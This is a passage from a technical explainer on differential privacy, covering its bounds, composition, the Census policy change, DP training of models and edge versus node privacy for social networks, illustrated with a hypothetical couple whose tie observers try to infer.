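At ε = 1, the noise is between −3 and +3 about 95% of the time. It doesn't depend on the count, so it would badly distort a count of 6 but barely affect a count of 60,000. It does grow in proportion to the sensitivity. If the office instead published how many evenings the neighbourhood's couples spent together in a month, one tie could change the total by 31, so the noise would have to be 31 times as large.

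Say the true count is 412 if the data include Ana and Ben's tie and 411 if they don't. The table compares the probability density of several published figures in the two cases, at ε = 1.

| Published figure | Density if the tie is in the data | Density if it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 409 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.37 |
| 411.5 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 1 |
| 413 | 0.184 | 0.068 | 2.72 |
| 420 | 0.00017 | 0.00006 | 2.72 |

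A figure of 420 is far less likely than 413, but it is no stronger evidence of the tie. A figure's distances from 412 and 411 differ by at most 1, so the ratio of the two densities always lies between 1/e and e.

### The ceiling on the odds

That ratio is the likelihood ratio of the published figure. Imagine an observer who knows everything in the office's data except whether it includes a tie between Ana and Ben. Only two datasets are then possible, x with the tie and x′ without it, and the definition says that no output can be more than e^ε times as probable under one as under the other. Since posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio,

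posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds.

The same reasoning in reverse shows that the release can't divide the odds by more than e^ε. Dwork and colleagues prove a similar limit for probabilities, but the limit on odds is more useful when the observer is already fairly sure. For example, multiplying a probability of 83% by 2.7 gives about 225%, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

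The derivation assumes that the tie changes only one unit of the data. Bailie and colleagues show that the limit can be much looser when one tie affects many records.

The table applies the ceiling to an observer at four stages of the earlier example of combining clues. Each entry is the highest probability the release could justify.

| Before the release | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
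| 0.1% (same city, some of the same accounts followed) | 0.11% | 0.27% | 95.7% |
| 4.8% (after the seaside coincidence alone) | 5.2% | 12.0% | 99.9% |
| 62% (after the first four everyday clues) | 63.9% | 81.3% | over 99.9% |
| 83% (after all five) | 84.2% | 92.9% | over 99.9% |

At ε = 1, a release can raise an observer's confidence in the tie from 0.1% to at most 0.27%. An observer who has already reached 83% from public posts can get to 93%. Both results satisfy the same guarantee, because DP limits only the change that the release causes, not the observer's starting confidence. If the office deleted the tie from its data before publishing anything, the second observer would still be at 83%.

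At ε = 1, the release can most change the beliefs of observers who start out unsure. The largest possible rise in an observer's confidence is about 24 percentage points, from 38% to 62%.

### What a better model can do with the release

The 2006 definition covers "all adversaries", whatever their skill, computing power or auxiliary information. Much encryption is safe only because breaking it would take too long, so a fast enough computer or a clever enough algorithm could defeat it. A DP mechanism instead hides the tie by adding real randomness, and no amount of computing can recover random numbers that the office drew and never published.

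A property called post-processing makes this precise. Let f be anything that an adversary does with the output, and let S be any set of results of f. Write T for the set of outputs that f turns into a result in S. Then

Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ T]
≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] = e^ε × Pr[f(M(x′)) ∈ S].

So f(M(x)) also satisfies ε-DP. If f makes random choices, as a language model does, it is a weighted average of functions that don't, and the inequality holds for the average as well.

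The function f could be an agent that reads the published figure alongside every public post in the city, reasons about them for a month and then names the couples it finds. Suppose it would name Ana and Ben with a probability of 2% if their tie were missing from the office's data. With the tie in the data, it would name them with a probability of at most 5.4%. This limit holds however well the agent reasons, even if it counts the same evidence several times, as long as it has no other access to the office's data, such as a stolen copy.

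Making full use of the release takes little intelligence. An observer who knows about the other 411 couples can compute the likelihood ratio with a pocket calculator, and a far more capable model would get the same number.

A capable model could help by finding out about the other 411. Most observers know too little about the rest of the data to change their odds by anything near the maximum factor of 2.7. If an observer's estimate of the number of other couples has a standard deviation of 20, even a published figure 40 higher than expected multiplies the odds for Ana and Ben by only about 1.1. An agent that had identified nearly every other couple in the neighbourhood could get close to 2.7. A stronger model can therefore learn more from the same release than a weaker one, but no more than the guarantee allows.

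The proof applies to a mechanism, though, and the program the office runs may not implement it correctly. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), a paper on auditing DP software, describes correct noise calibration as the core challenge of implementation. For example, suppose both partners fill in a form, and the program counts the forms that mention a partner. One tie now changes the count by 2, but the programmer has left the sensitivity at 1. The office believes it is publishing at ε = 1 when the true value is 2, so an observer's confidence that the tie exists could rise from 0.1% to 0.73%. A model that is good at finding bugs might well notice and exploit this, but the flaw is in the program, not in the definition, and a correct program would remove it.

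### Adding up several releases

Most organisations publish more than one figure. According to the blog post *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, the greatest threat to privacy comes from combining several pieces of information. The observer got from 0.1% to 83% in the same way, by combining information from public posts. DP has an exact rule for combinations, which Steinke (2022) calls the most important property of DP in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*.

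Suppose one release satisfies DP with ε₁ and another, with its own independent noise, satisfies it with ε₂. The probability of seeing output a from the first and b from the second is the product of the two probabilities. Moving from x′ to x multiplies the first probability by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it multiplies their product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The two releases together therefore satisfy DP with ε₁ + ε₂.

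Ten releases at ε = 1, each strict on its own, therefore satisfy DP with a total ε of 10. This limits the odds multiplier to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which can amount to almost no protection. An observer who starts at 0.1% could reach about 96%.

The observer would get that far only if all ten figures gave the strongest possible evidence of the tie, which is extremely unlikely. Suppose all ten are noisy counts like the one above, and Ana and Ben really are a couple. Some of the noise will make the tie look less likely, and the ten likelihood ratios will typically multiply to about 40 (the exponential of the expected logarithm of their product). This would raise the observer's probability that Ana and Ben are a couple from 0.1% to about 4%.

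Still, the office has to keep count of its answers, because noise averages out. If it answered the same question 100 times at ε = 1 with fresh noise each time, the average of the answers would usually be within 0.3 of the truth, and anyone could tell 411 from 412. Dwork and colleagues describe ε as a "privacy budget", and each answer uses up part of it. When the budget is gone, the office stops answering. The refusal reveals nothing about the data, because it depends only on the questions people have asked.

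The budget also limits an adversary who chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. An agent would work this way, perhaps asking for the number of couples in the neighbourhood, then on one street, then in one building. However well the agent plans its questions, the sum of the epsilons limits what it can learn from all the answers together.

Simple addition can overstate the total ε. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, worked out exactly how quickly the guarantee weakens as releases accumulate. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, addition again gives 10, but if the office accepts a δ of less than one in a million, their result lowers the total to 5. All 100 releases are so unlikely to point the same way that the small δ covers that case. The reduction is much smaller for a few large releases. Ten releases at ε = 1 come down only to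 8, and that requires a δ of nearly 4%, which is far too high.

Unlike k-anonymity, which can fail when somebody joins two k-anonymous tables, DP degrades in a predictable way. A hospital and an insurer that publish separately, without knowing about each other, still produce a combined release whose ε is the sum of theirs. (Neither of them will know the total, however.)

The sum includes only releases that satisfy DP. An exact table has no finite ε, and neither does a photograph of Ben's running shoes. The five everyday clues in the earlier example had a combined likelihood ratio of 4,800, or about e^8.5, so the posts moved the observer roughly as far as DP releases with a total ε of 8.5 could in the worst case. But the next post could have any likelihood ratio, and no privacy budget limits the total across posts.

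### How often an attack can succeed

The odds bound describes the most revealing output a mechanism could produce, even if that output almost never occurs. At large ε, this makes the guarantee look weaker than it is. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds an attack's success rate, averaged over all the mechanism's possible outputs.

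Their limit uses a way of describing DP as a test. A tester sees the release and has to decide whether a particular record was in the data. Testers who accept more false alarms can miss fewer real cases. For each false alarm rate α, the function f(α) gives the lowest miss rate that any tester could achieve, so f is a curve that shows the best possible trade-off for that mechanism. If all anyone knows is that the mechanism satisfies ε-DP, the curve is

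f(α) = max{0, 1 − e^ε × α, e^(−ε) × (1 − α)}.

At ε = 1, a tester who accepts a 10% false alarm rate can catch at most 27% of real cases.

Now suppose an attacker wants to learn something about a record, such as whose it is or what it contains, and has some chance of succeeding without the release. This chance is the baseline. Kulynych and colleagues prove that

success with the release ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

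The proof compares running the mechanism on data that include the target's record with running it on the same data without that record. The curve f limits how much the attacker's success can differ between the two cases. When the record is left out, the output doesn't depend on it, so the attacker can't do better than the baseline, however clever the method. The rest of the proof averages over all the records the target might have.

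For Ana and Ben at ε = 1, this gives a limit of 0.27% when the baseline is 0.1%, the same as the odds bound. When the baseline is 83%, the limit is 94%, slightly looser than the 93% from the odds bound. The odds bound is tighter there because it relies on the secret having only two possible values, while the newer bound also covers attacks that guess a name, an address or a whole record.

The newer bound improves on older ones when a mechanism's full curve is known. Kulynych and colleagues applied it to the 2020 US Census, whose published state-level figures satisfy DP with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The odds multiplier at that ε is about 40,000, which suggests no protection. A standard analysis based only on ε and δ likewise allows an attacker's chance of success to rise by more than 99 percentage points. A more careful method, based on a different measure of the distance between output distributions,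 lowers that limit to 73 points, and using the full curve lowers it to 52.

The 52 points are the largest gain an attacker can make from any baseline. If the curve is symmetric, as it is when the definition applies to each pair of datasets in both orders, the worst case is an attacker whose chance of success rises from 24% to 76%, which is still a lot. But the attacker in this analysis knows every record in the Census except one, and most real attackers know much less.

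Kulynych and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to learn whether somebody has a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and put the attacker's gain in accuracy at under 0.001 percentage points. This small gain is weak reassurance, because their baseline is the success rate of the best guess without the release, and guessing that nobody has the disease is right 99.99% of the time. Even a release that printed everyone's diagnosis would raise that rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Hidden couples are also rare, so the odds are a better measure than accuracy of what a release reveals about them.

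The tighter analysis lets publishers reach the same level of risk with less noise. In one test, Kulynych and colleagues trained a small language model to classify texts as positive or negative, and capped the attacker's gain at 15 points. The model classified 52% of texts correctly under the older method and 70% under theirs, which needed about 20% less noise.

### The Census without noise

The Census Bureau will not use DP in its new statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect in June, bars the Bureau from adding random noise to anything it publishes. The Bureau must make figures less detailed instead, for example by rounding them or grouping ages into ranges, and may withhold figures as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that people had complained that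 noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The order doesn't affect products the Bureau has already published, so the DP guarantee on the 2020 figures still holds.

A method can satisfy DP only if it uses randomness or ignores the data, whatever ε the publisher chooses. Suppose the office rounds its count of couples to the nearest 10. If the count is 412 with Ana and Ben's tie and 411 without it, both round to 410 and the release reveals nothing about them. If the counts are 415 and 414, they round to 420 and 410, and an observer who knows about all the other couples learns for certain whether Ana and Ben are a couple. Rounding may hide the tie for most counts, but it can't guarantee a limit on what the release reveals.

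Rounding and grouping may still protect people well against observers who know little. Like k-anonymity, though, their protection depends on the adversary, so the Bureau would have to reassess the risk as models improve. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe. He says the Bureau adopted DP after finding that swapping details between records did not stop people from reconstructing individual records from its tables. Of the methods that did stop this, he says, DP kept the statistics most useful. The Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 Census in mid-2027, which should give some evidence of whether his prediction is right.

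### Where a stronger model makes a difference

In both bounds, the mechanism alone determines the multiplier or curve, and the observer affects only the starting point. Kulynych and colleagues describe two attackers common in assessments of medical data. A "marketer" has no particular person in mind and can only guess from how common a condition is in the population. A "journalist" targets one person and first searches public sources for information about them. They suggest modelling the journalist's starting point as a guess from the target's demographics, such as age and sex.

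That describes reasonably well what a busy stranger would find out, but not what an agent could find out by spending a few dollars to read everything Ana, Ben and Chloe have ever posted. If the survey office assumes that an observer starts at 0.1%, it will calculate that a release at ε = 1 adds at most 0.17 percentage points. If the observer has used an agent and starts at 62%, the same release could add almost 20 points. The ε and the guarantee are the same in both cases, but the office has underestimated the harm by a factor of more than 100.

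Kulynych and colleagues warn that a publisher could exploit this by choosing a baseline that is too low, which would make a release look safer than it is. A publisher could also do this unintentionally, by keeping a baseline that was realistic before agents could search the web. For high-risk releases, Kulynych and colleagues recommend reporting the largest gain over all possible baselines instead of choosing one, as with the 52 points for the Census. That figure won't need revising when a better model comes out.

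The gain shrinks again when the observer is already nearly certain. At ε = 1, an observer who starts at 99% certainty can reach at most 99.6%, so the release hardly matters to Ana and Ben in that case.

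## Why does differential privacy not limit inference from posts that are already public?

Using only public posts, the observer became 83% sure that Ana and Ben are a couple, and DP does not limit that confidence. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, describe DP as a property of the algorithm that analyses data, not of the data. Ana's photographs reached viewers without passing through such an algorithm, so there is no ε to calculate.

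One could still treat posting as a mechanism that outputs its input unchanged, M(x) = x. Let x be Ana's account with the picture of her worktop, and x′ the same account without it. The probability of the output x is 1 if the picture is there and 0 if it isn't, so the definition would require

1 ≤ e^ε × 0,

which no ε satisfies. The looser version of DP works only with δ = 1, and every mechanism satisfies that. Adding noise to a picture before posting it would create a real mechanism, but people post their pictures as they are.

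Applying differential privacy after the posts are public does not prevent inference from them either. Suppose a research team downloads every public post in the city and publishes, at ε = 1, a noisy estimate of how many couples live there. The guarantee limits how much the estimate depends on Ana's posts, but an observer can still read those posts online.

### Terry Gross's height

Even if every organisation used DP perfectly, an observer could still expose people by combining the releases with other sources. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can rule this out, and illustrated the result with an example about the American radio presenter Terry Gross.

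Suppose a person's exact height is private, and an office publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height from the table. Without the table, the adversary knows very little about her height, and a reader who has only the table learns nothing specific about her.

Adding noise to the average doesn't help. Suppose the office measured 10,000 Lithuanian women whose heights all lie within a range of 36 inches. Changing one woman's height moves the average by at most 36 / 10,000 = 0.0036 inches. At ε = 1, the noise would be smaller than about a hundredth of an inch 95% of the time, so the adversary would still learn Terry Gross's height almost exactly.

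The same trick works for any secret if an insider knows both the secret and the data. Suppose the insider knows that Ana and Ben are a couple, and that couples in the survey have lived together for 11 years on average. The insider tells the observer that Ana and Ben are a couple if and only if the average is above nine years. Outsiders think the average is as likely to be above nine years as below it, so this hint alone leaves the observer's estimate at 0.1%. Then the office publishes the average under DP, the figure comes out very close to 11, and the observer is certain that they are a couple.

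One DP figure has taken the observer from 0.1% to certainty about Ana and Ben's tie. This does not breach the ceiling on the odds, which applies to an observer who knows everything in the data except the tie. That observer would already have known the average and decoded the hint before the release. Everyone else can learn the tie from the release because the hint links it to the average, which depends on every couple in the survey, and DP allows readers to learn such figures accurately.

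### The general proof

Dwork and Naor count a release as useful if it lets readers answer questions whose answers they couldn't have predicted. They write those answers as a string of bits, w, and the secret as an ℓ-bit string, y. In the simplest case, where readers learn all of w, the proof has four steps.

1. The insider picks a random seed s and uses it to condense w into a string r of ℓ bits. To anyone who doesn't know w, r looks like a series of coin tosses.
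2. The insider flips each bit of y wherever r has a 1. The result is written y ⊕ r. The insider gives the adversary s and y ⊕ r as the hint.
3. Without the release, the hint is useless, because flipping bits at random turns any secret into random bits.
4. With the release, the adversary knows w, uses s to compute r, and flips the same bits back to get y.

Cryptographers call r a one-time pad. The method needs w to have at least three bits of unpredictability for each bit of the secret, plus a safety margin.

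A mechanism that adds noise gives readers only an approximation of w, and the insider can't know which approximation they will see. Dwork and Naor handle this with a "fuzzy extractor", which produces the same r from any string close enough to the original. The nine-year threshold served the same purpose for Ana and Ben, since a little noise couldn't move the average from 11 to below 9. The method would fail only if the noise were heavy enough to make the answers useless.

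For the simplest case, they show that the release raises the adversary's chance of finding a secret by at least

1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^(−ℓ)).

γ is the chance that the data contain no secret of that length, μ is an adversary's best chance of success with the release but no hint, and η measures how far r is from perfect coin tosses. When all three are small, the hint and the release together nearly always expose a secret that neither would expose alone.

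Dwork and Naor admit that their adversary is "arguably contrived". An insider who wanted to expose Ana and Ben could just tell people about them. The proof shows that no office that publishes something useful can achieve Dalenius's aim, whatever technique it uses. With such an adversary, though, it doesn't show that ordinary releases often expose people.

Encryption can achieve a very similar aim because the sender gives the key to the recipient but not to the eavesdropper. Dwork points out in *Differential Privacy* that a statistical release has no such key. Its intended reader is the public, which includes the adversary.

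### The risk of taking part

The adversary can work out Terry Gross's height whether or not the office measured her. Dwork treats this as the reason to change the goal. An office can't guarantee that its statistics will harm nobody, but it can guarantee that any particular harm is about as likely whether or not a given person takes part, so a person gains almost nothing by lying or refusing to answer.

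This helps Ana when she receives a survey form, because she knows that her answers will make little difference to what anyone learns about her. She has no similar assurance when she posts a picture, because nothing limits in advance how much it can reveal.

### Learning the pattern from protected data

The Terry Gross adversary needs to know something very odd. In *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, Cormode (2010) replaced this knowledge with a much more ordinary assumption, that a person resembles others of the same age, sex, education and so on. He then tested how well an attacker could predict private details from statistics published under DP.

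The attacker asks for counts, such as how many married people in the data work more than 60 hours a week, and receives them with noise added. From the counts, the attacker builds a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that predicts the value s of a private detail from m known details t₁ to t_m. It picks the s that gives the largest value of

Pr[s] × Pr[t₁ | s] × Pr[t₂ | s] × … × Pr[t_m | s].

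This is nearly the same arithmetic as for Ana and Ben, with the clues treated as independent.

Each person affects at most m of the counts the attacker needs, so the noise stays small. For ε between 0.1 and 1, it typically changes a count by a few to a few dozen. That is enough to hide one person, but it barely affects a proportion calculated from thousands of people.

Cormode used a census-like survey of 30,718 adults. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 45% of the time for marital status and 13% of the time for occupation, which had 14 categories. His classifier beat this kind of guessing, and its accuracy fell only gradually as he added noise. Even at ε = 0.01, a stricter privacy setting than almost anyone uses, it still had some predictive power. For marital status, it assigned more than 80% confidence to its predictions for roughly a quarter of the people. Its confident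 predictions were correct up to 85% of the time across the private details he tested.

Cormode also ran the classifier on people whose records he had left out of the counts, and it was about as accurate for them, as the DP guarantee would lead one to expect. Staying out of the survey does not protect a person from the classifier, because it learns from other people's records.

Cormode compared this with Daniel Kifer's attack on ℓ-diverse data, which also uses a naive Bayes classifier. When each group contained seven people with different occupations, Kifer's attack guessed occupation correctly less than 30% of the time, less often than the classifier Cormode built from DP counts. So at some settings, the older technique, ℓ-diversity, helped an attacker less than DP did. However, Kifer's attack does much better on small groups, and DP's guarantee holds against every attack.

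Marital status is much easier to predict than a private social tie, which is far rarer, and the classifier couldn't name anyone's spouse. But it is still possible to learn a general pattern from protected data and apply it to somebody else's public posts.

Suppose a platform studies 10,000 couples and 10,000 other pairs, and counts how many in each group posted from the same small town on the same weekend. The true counts are 2,000 and 40, matching the invented rates of 20% and 0.4% in the seaside example. The platform publishes both at ε = 1, so each published count is usually within 3 of the true one. An observer can then usually calculate a likelihood ratio between about 46 and 54, when the true ratio is 50. Applied to Ana and Ben's seaside pictures, that ratio raises the estimated probability that they are a couple from 0.1% to between 4.4% and 5.1%, even if they weren't in the study.

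More noise would blur the ratio only by making the study less accurate for everyone. *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) notes more generally that noise added to individual records largely cancels out in their sum, so DP gives only weak protection to facts about a whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a certain diagnosis. A company that wants to hide such a fact needs a different method.

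### Training the model with differential privacy

An AI company could use DP when it trains a model. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016.

In ordinary training, a program processes examples in batches. For each example, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how to adjust the model's parameters to do better on that example. The program averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next batch.

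DP-SGD adds two operations. It first clips each gradient g, shrinking it if its length is above a fixed limit C:

clipped g = g × min(1, C / length of g).

It then sums the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ sets the strength of the noise. Clipping limits how much one example can change the sum, which is also the purpose of working out the sensitivity of a count.

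Suppose a batch has 1,000 pictures, and C and σ are both 1. One picture can push the model in any given direction by at most 1, which is about the size of the noise in that direction. If 300 of the pictures push the model the same way, perhaps because they all show that people who share a home have two toothbrushes, together they can push it by up to 300. The noise therefore hides details that appear in only one picture, but most of the pattern shared by many pictures remains.

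Training takes many thousands of steps. The program tracks the privacy loss across all of them, as the survey office does across several releases, and computes a total ε and δ. Because of post-processing, this total covers anything the model is later prompted to write.

Differential privacy offers fairly narrow protection. Say Ana once posted a picture with the caption "Ben has finally learned to cook", and a company trained a model on it. If the company used DP-SGD with a small ε and one person's account as the privacy unit, the model would answer a question about Ana's partner almost as if it had been trained without her account. If the unit was one picture, the protection for an account with many pictures would be much weaker. Protection also weakens when several people post about the same relationship. Suppose ε is 1 per account, and Ana, Ben, Chloe and Ben's mother have all posted evidence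 of the relationship. Leaving δ aside, the four accounts together could multiply the probability of an answer by up to e⁴, or about 55.

The guarantee also takes the user's question as given. For any question q and any answer a, it has the form

Pr[model trained with Ana's posts answers q with a] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model trained without them answers q with a] + δ.

The same input q appears on both sides of the guarantee, and it can contain every picture Ana has posted. If a user uploads Ana's account, or an agent downloads it during a task, the model reads the posts directly. It could then name Ben with 95% probability, whichever of the two datasets it was trained on, without violating the guarantee.

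The test of Argus on invented users is good evidence that memorised training data isn't the main problem. Argus couldn't have memorised anything about people who don't exist, but it still inferred most of the facts that their posts leaked. To do this, it needed the posts, which it read during the test, and general knowledge of how people live, which DP-SGD is designed to preserve.

The clipping and noise in DP-SGD usually make a model less capable, which might still protect Ana a little. But the observer chooses the model and would have no reason to choose a less capable one.

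### Where privacy research has looked

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, distinguish the roles a model can play in leaking private information. It acts as a data store when it repeats its training data, as an inference engine when it works out where somebody took a photograph, and as a search engine when it gathers scattered facts from the web. DP training addresses the data store role. Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have exaggerated the danger that models will repeat rare passages from the huge text collections used in their initial training. They consider the danger real when a company trains a finished model further on a small set of private data, such as customers' messages, so DP training is useful there.

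For the search role, they give the example of ChatGPT's deep research tool, which found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. No training method could have prevented the tool from finding the name, because it read the name on the page.

GPT-4.1 sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the kind of incident each addressed.

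| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Models repeating training data | 48.4% |
| Exposure of users' chats by the provider | 43.6% |
| Inferring private attributes | 5.8% |
| Leaks through agents and connected tools | 2.0% |
| Gathering scattered public facts | 0.2% |

The 0.2% is about three papers, and it is unreliable because GPT-4.1 misclassified about 4% of the papers in a check of 50. The selection also left out studies that didn't involve modern AI, such as most of the early work on friendships and locations, and it ended before the tests of 2026. But errors of that size can't explain a gap between 92% and 8%, so researchers have clearly studied what models remember and what providers store far more than what models can infer.

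### Whether learning from a pattern violates privacy

Many of the people who developed DP don't regard the classifier's predictions as a privacy problem, a view they set out in a 2021 argument over the US Census. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues had used Census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with DP data as with the older data, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that DP might not protect everyone's privacy.

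Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, reply that the result shows DP working as intended. The predictor contains a pattern linking surnames, places and ethnicity. Its prediction for a woman changes if she moves across the country, so the prediction isn't a fact about her taken from her Census form. Calling it a violation, they argue, would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

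In *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning*, Ji, Lipton and Elkan (2014) also separate individual privacy from "population privacy", which a release might violate by showing that members of some family are prone to a genetic condition. They use "privacy" only for individuals, since people can't easily protect themselves from what others' data reveal.

Critics respond that if Ana can't protect herself from an inference by withholding her data, that could be a reason to worry more about it. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, treat the exclusion of these inferences as an assumption of DP and study how much private information the inferences reveal. Cormode argues that an attacker who is confident about somebody's secret doesn't care whether the victim took part in the study. An insurer couldn't afford to run a large genetic study to screen its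 customers, but it can use the published results of one for free. Wrong predictions can do as much damage as right ones, for instance if the insurer refuses cover because of them.

*Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), by the European regulators of the Article 29 Working Party, lists inference among the attacks that anonymous data must withstand. It also warns that even properly anonymised data can harm people's privacy when used for profiling. Its discussion of DP concentrates on attackers who combine many queries. A privacy budget addresses that problem but doesn't stop anyone from learning a general pattern.

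In *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer argue, much as statistical offices do, that only useless datasets would pass a test that forbids all inference. They propose judging an inference by whether it rests on one person's record or on a large group, and by how much harm it could do. To check whether it rests on one person's record, they predict a private detail about that person from the anonymised data, remove the person's record, anonymise the data again and repeat the prediction. If the two predictions are about the same, the inference came from the group.

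They accept, however, that some inferences about groups are harmful, so they want an ethics committee to review releases. They also point out that a group can be too small to count as one. Learning something about a city's residents is fine, but learning it about the residents of one building may not be, depending on the building's size.

The regulators have since moved towards this view. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would update the 2014 opinion. The draft was open for public comment until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). Under the draft, an inference counts against a dataset only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and could not have come from general knowledge or population-wide data. When nobody can trace how a program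 reached its conclusion, the draft suggests the same comparison with and without the person's record.

In one of the draft's examples, somebody may infer from the statement that green is a popular colour that Connor likes green. The general statement remains anonymous, but "Connor likes green" is personal data, and whoever holds it must treat it as such. In another example, a bank learns from anonymised loan records which kinds of customer tend not to repay, and uses this to assess a new applicant. The loan records can still count as anonymous, even if the bank refuses the applicant a loan because of them.

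### Applying the defenders' test to Ana and Ben

Bun and colleagues' defence of statistical inference covers only part of Ana and Ben's case. The observer used both general knowledge, such as the fact that couples are more likely than other pairs to post from the same places, and specific information, such as the matching worktops and Chloe's picture of the dinner. The defence applies only to the general knowledge.

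The EDPB defines a person's record as everything in the data known to relate to that person, for example all the photographs that show the same face. Ana's record would therefore include Chloe's pictures of her as well as her own posts. Without that record, the observer would have only general knowledge about pairs like Ana and Ben, and the estimate would be 0.1% instead of 83%. By this comparison, which DP's defenders use themselves, the inference depends almost entirely on Ana's own data. They would call it a privacy failure if a survey office had published a table that allowed the same inference.

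They could reply that Ana chose to publish her posts, while people who answer a survey rely on a promise of confidentiality. That distinction is fair for the walks and the food, but weaker for the dinner picture, which Chloe posted, and for the worktop, which revealed nothing until Ben's running shoes appeared in front of the same one.

European law limits how the posts may be used even though they are public. The EDPB counts a picture of a person as information relating to that person. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to web scraping, the automated collection of material from websites, when it involves personal data. The EDPB also expects AI agents to cut the time needed to find and combine public sources, so data that its holder once safely treated as anonymous may no longer be anonymous.

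These rules govern what people may do with the posts but don't limit what somebody could conclude from them. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so a company that scraped the city's posts to compile a list of couples would have to comply, but a jealous ex who privately asked an agent about Ana might not.

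## Does differential privacy hide a relationship when the network itself is the protected data?

Differential privacy can't limit what an observer learns from public posts, but a platform also holds data that never becomes public. Suppose Ana and Ben are connected on a social network and both keep their contact lists private. The platform knows every connection between its users and publishes only statistics about these connections, with differential privacy. Outsiders can learn about the hidden connections only through those statistics, so the guarantee applies. This is about the most favourable case for a formal limit, but it still isn't obvious that the guarantee hides a relationship.

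### One tie or one person

Before adding any noise, the platform has to choose a privacy unit. *N2E* (Hu, Ding and Dong, 2025) describes the two usual choices. Under edge DP, the unit is one tie, so the definition compares networks that differ by one tie. Under node DP, the unit is one person, so it compares networks that differ by one person and all of that person's ties. In both cases, adding or removing that unit changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε.

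Edge DP hides whether the platform's data include the tie between Ana and Ben, but not how many friends Ana has. Hu and colleagues put the average Facebook user's friend count at about 130. At ε = 1, removing 130 ties could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^130, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. Edge DP also leaves profile details unprotected, as Hehir, Niu and Slavković (2025) point out in *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*. A platform could satisfy edge DP while publishing everyone's relationship status.

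Node DP hides whether Ana is on the platform, how many friends she has and who they are. Its protection for a single tie can be weaker than ε suggests. In the version where each step adds or removes one person, the networks with and without Ana and Ben's tie are two steps apart, because deleting Ana from either gives the same network. The probability of any output can then differ between them by a factor of up to e^(2ε), or 7.4 at ε = 1. In another version, any change to one person's ties counts as a single step, and the limit is e^ε.

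*Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (Jiang, Pei and colleagues, 2021) includes partition privacy, which protects a larger unit, a whole separate group of people. This would hide a relationship and all its effects within the group. It suits data made up of many unconnected networks, such as one per school, but on a large platform nearly everyone belongs to the same connected network.

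### The price in noise

The number of triangles, or sets of three people who all know each other, is a standard measure of how close-knit a network is. It is hard to publish under DP because one tie can belong to many triangles. Rastogi, Hay and colleagues show in *Relationship Privacy* (2009) that in a network of m people, a single tie can change the count by m − 2 if the two people have everyone else as a mutual friend.

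The table is for an invented platform with 10,000 users and 500,000 triangles. It gives the average size of the Laplace noise that each kind of DP requires at ε = 1, with and without a limit of 200 ties per person.

| Limit on ties | Edge DP | Node DP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,998 | 49,985,001 |
| 200 per person | 199 | 19,900 |

Without a limit on ties, the noise under node DP is about 100 times the true triangle count. With the limit, it is about 4% of the count, compared with 0.04% under edge DP. Node DP needs more noise because one person with 200 friends can belong to 19,900 triangles, while one tie can belong to only 199.

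The limit is difficult to enforce. Suppose the platform deletes everyone with more than 200 ties, and everyone has exactly 200. If one newcomer befriends them all, they all exceed the limit and the whole network disappears. Hu and colleagues use a more stable rule, which puts all possible ties in a fixed order and keeps a tie only if it is among the first 200 for both people. Adding one person then changes at most 200 + k ties, where k is the number of people who already had at least 200. Their program also estimates a suitable limit privately, since the true maximum number of ties could reveal something about the most popular user. It then runs an ordinary edge-DP mechanism, with ε divided by a bound on the number of ties one person can change.

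This method cut the error in counting ties by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with earlier node-DP methods. Most research still uses edge DP, which gives weaker protection. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 16 methods for generating artificial networks, of which 14 use edge DP and two use node DP.

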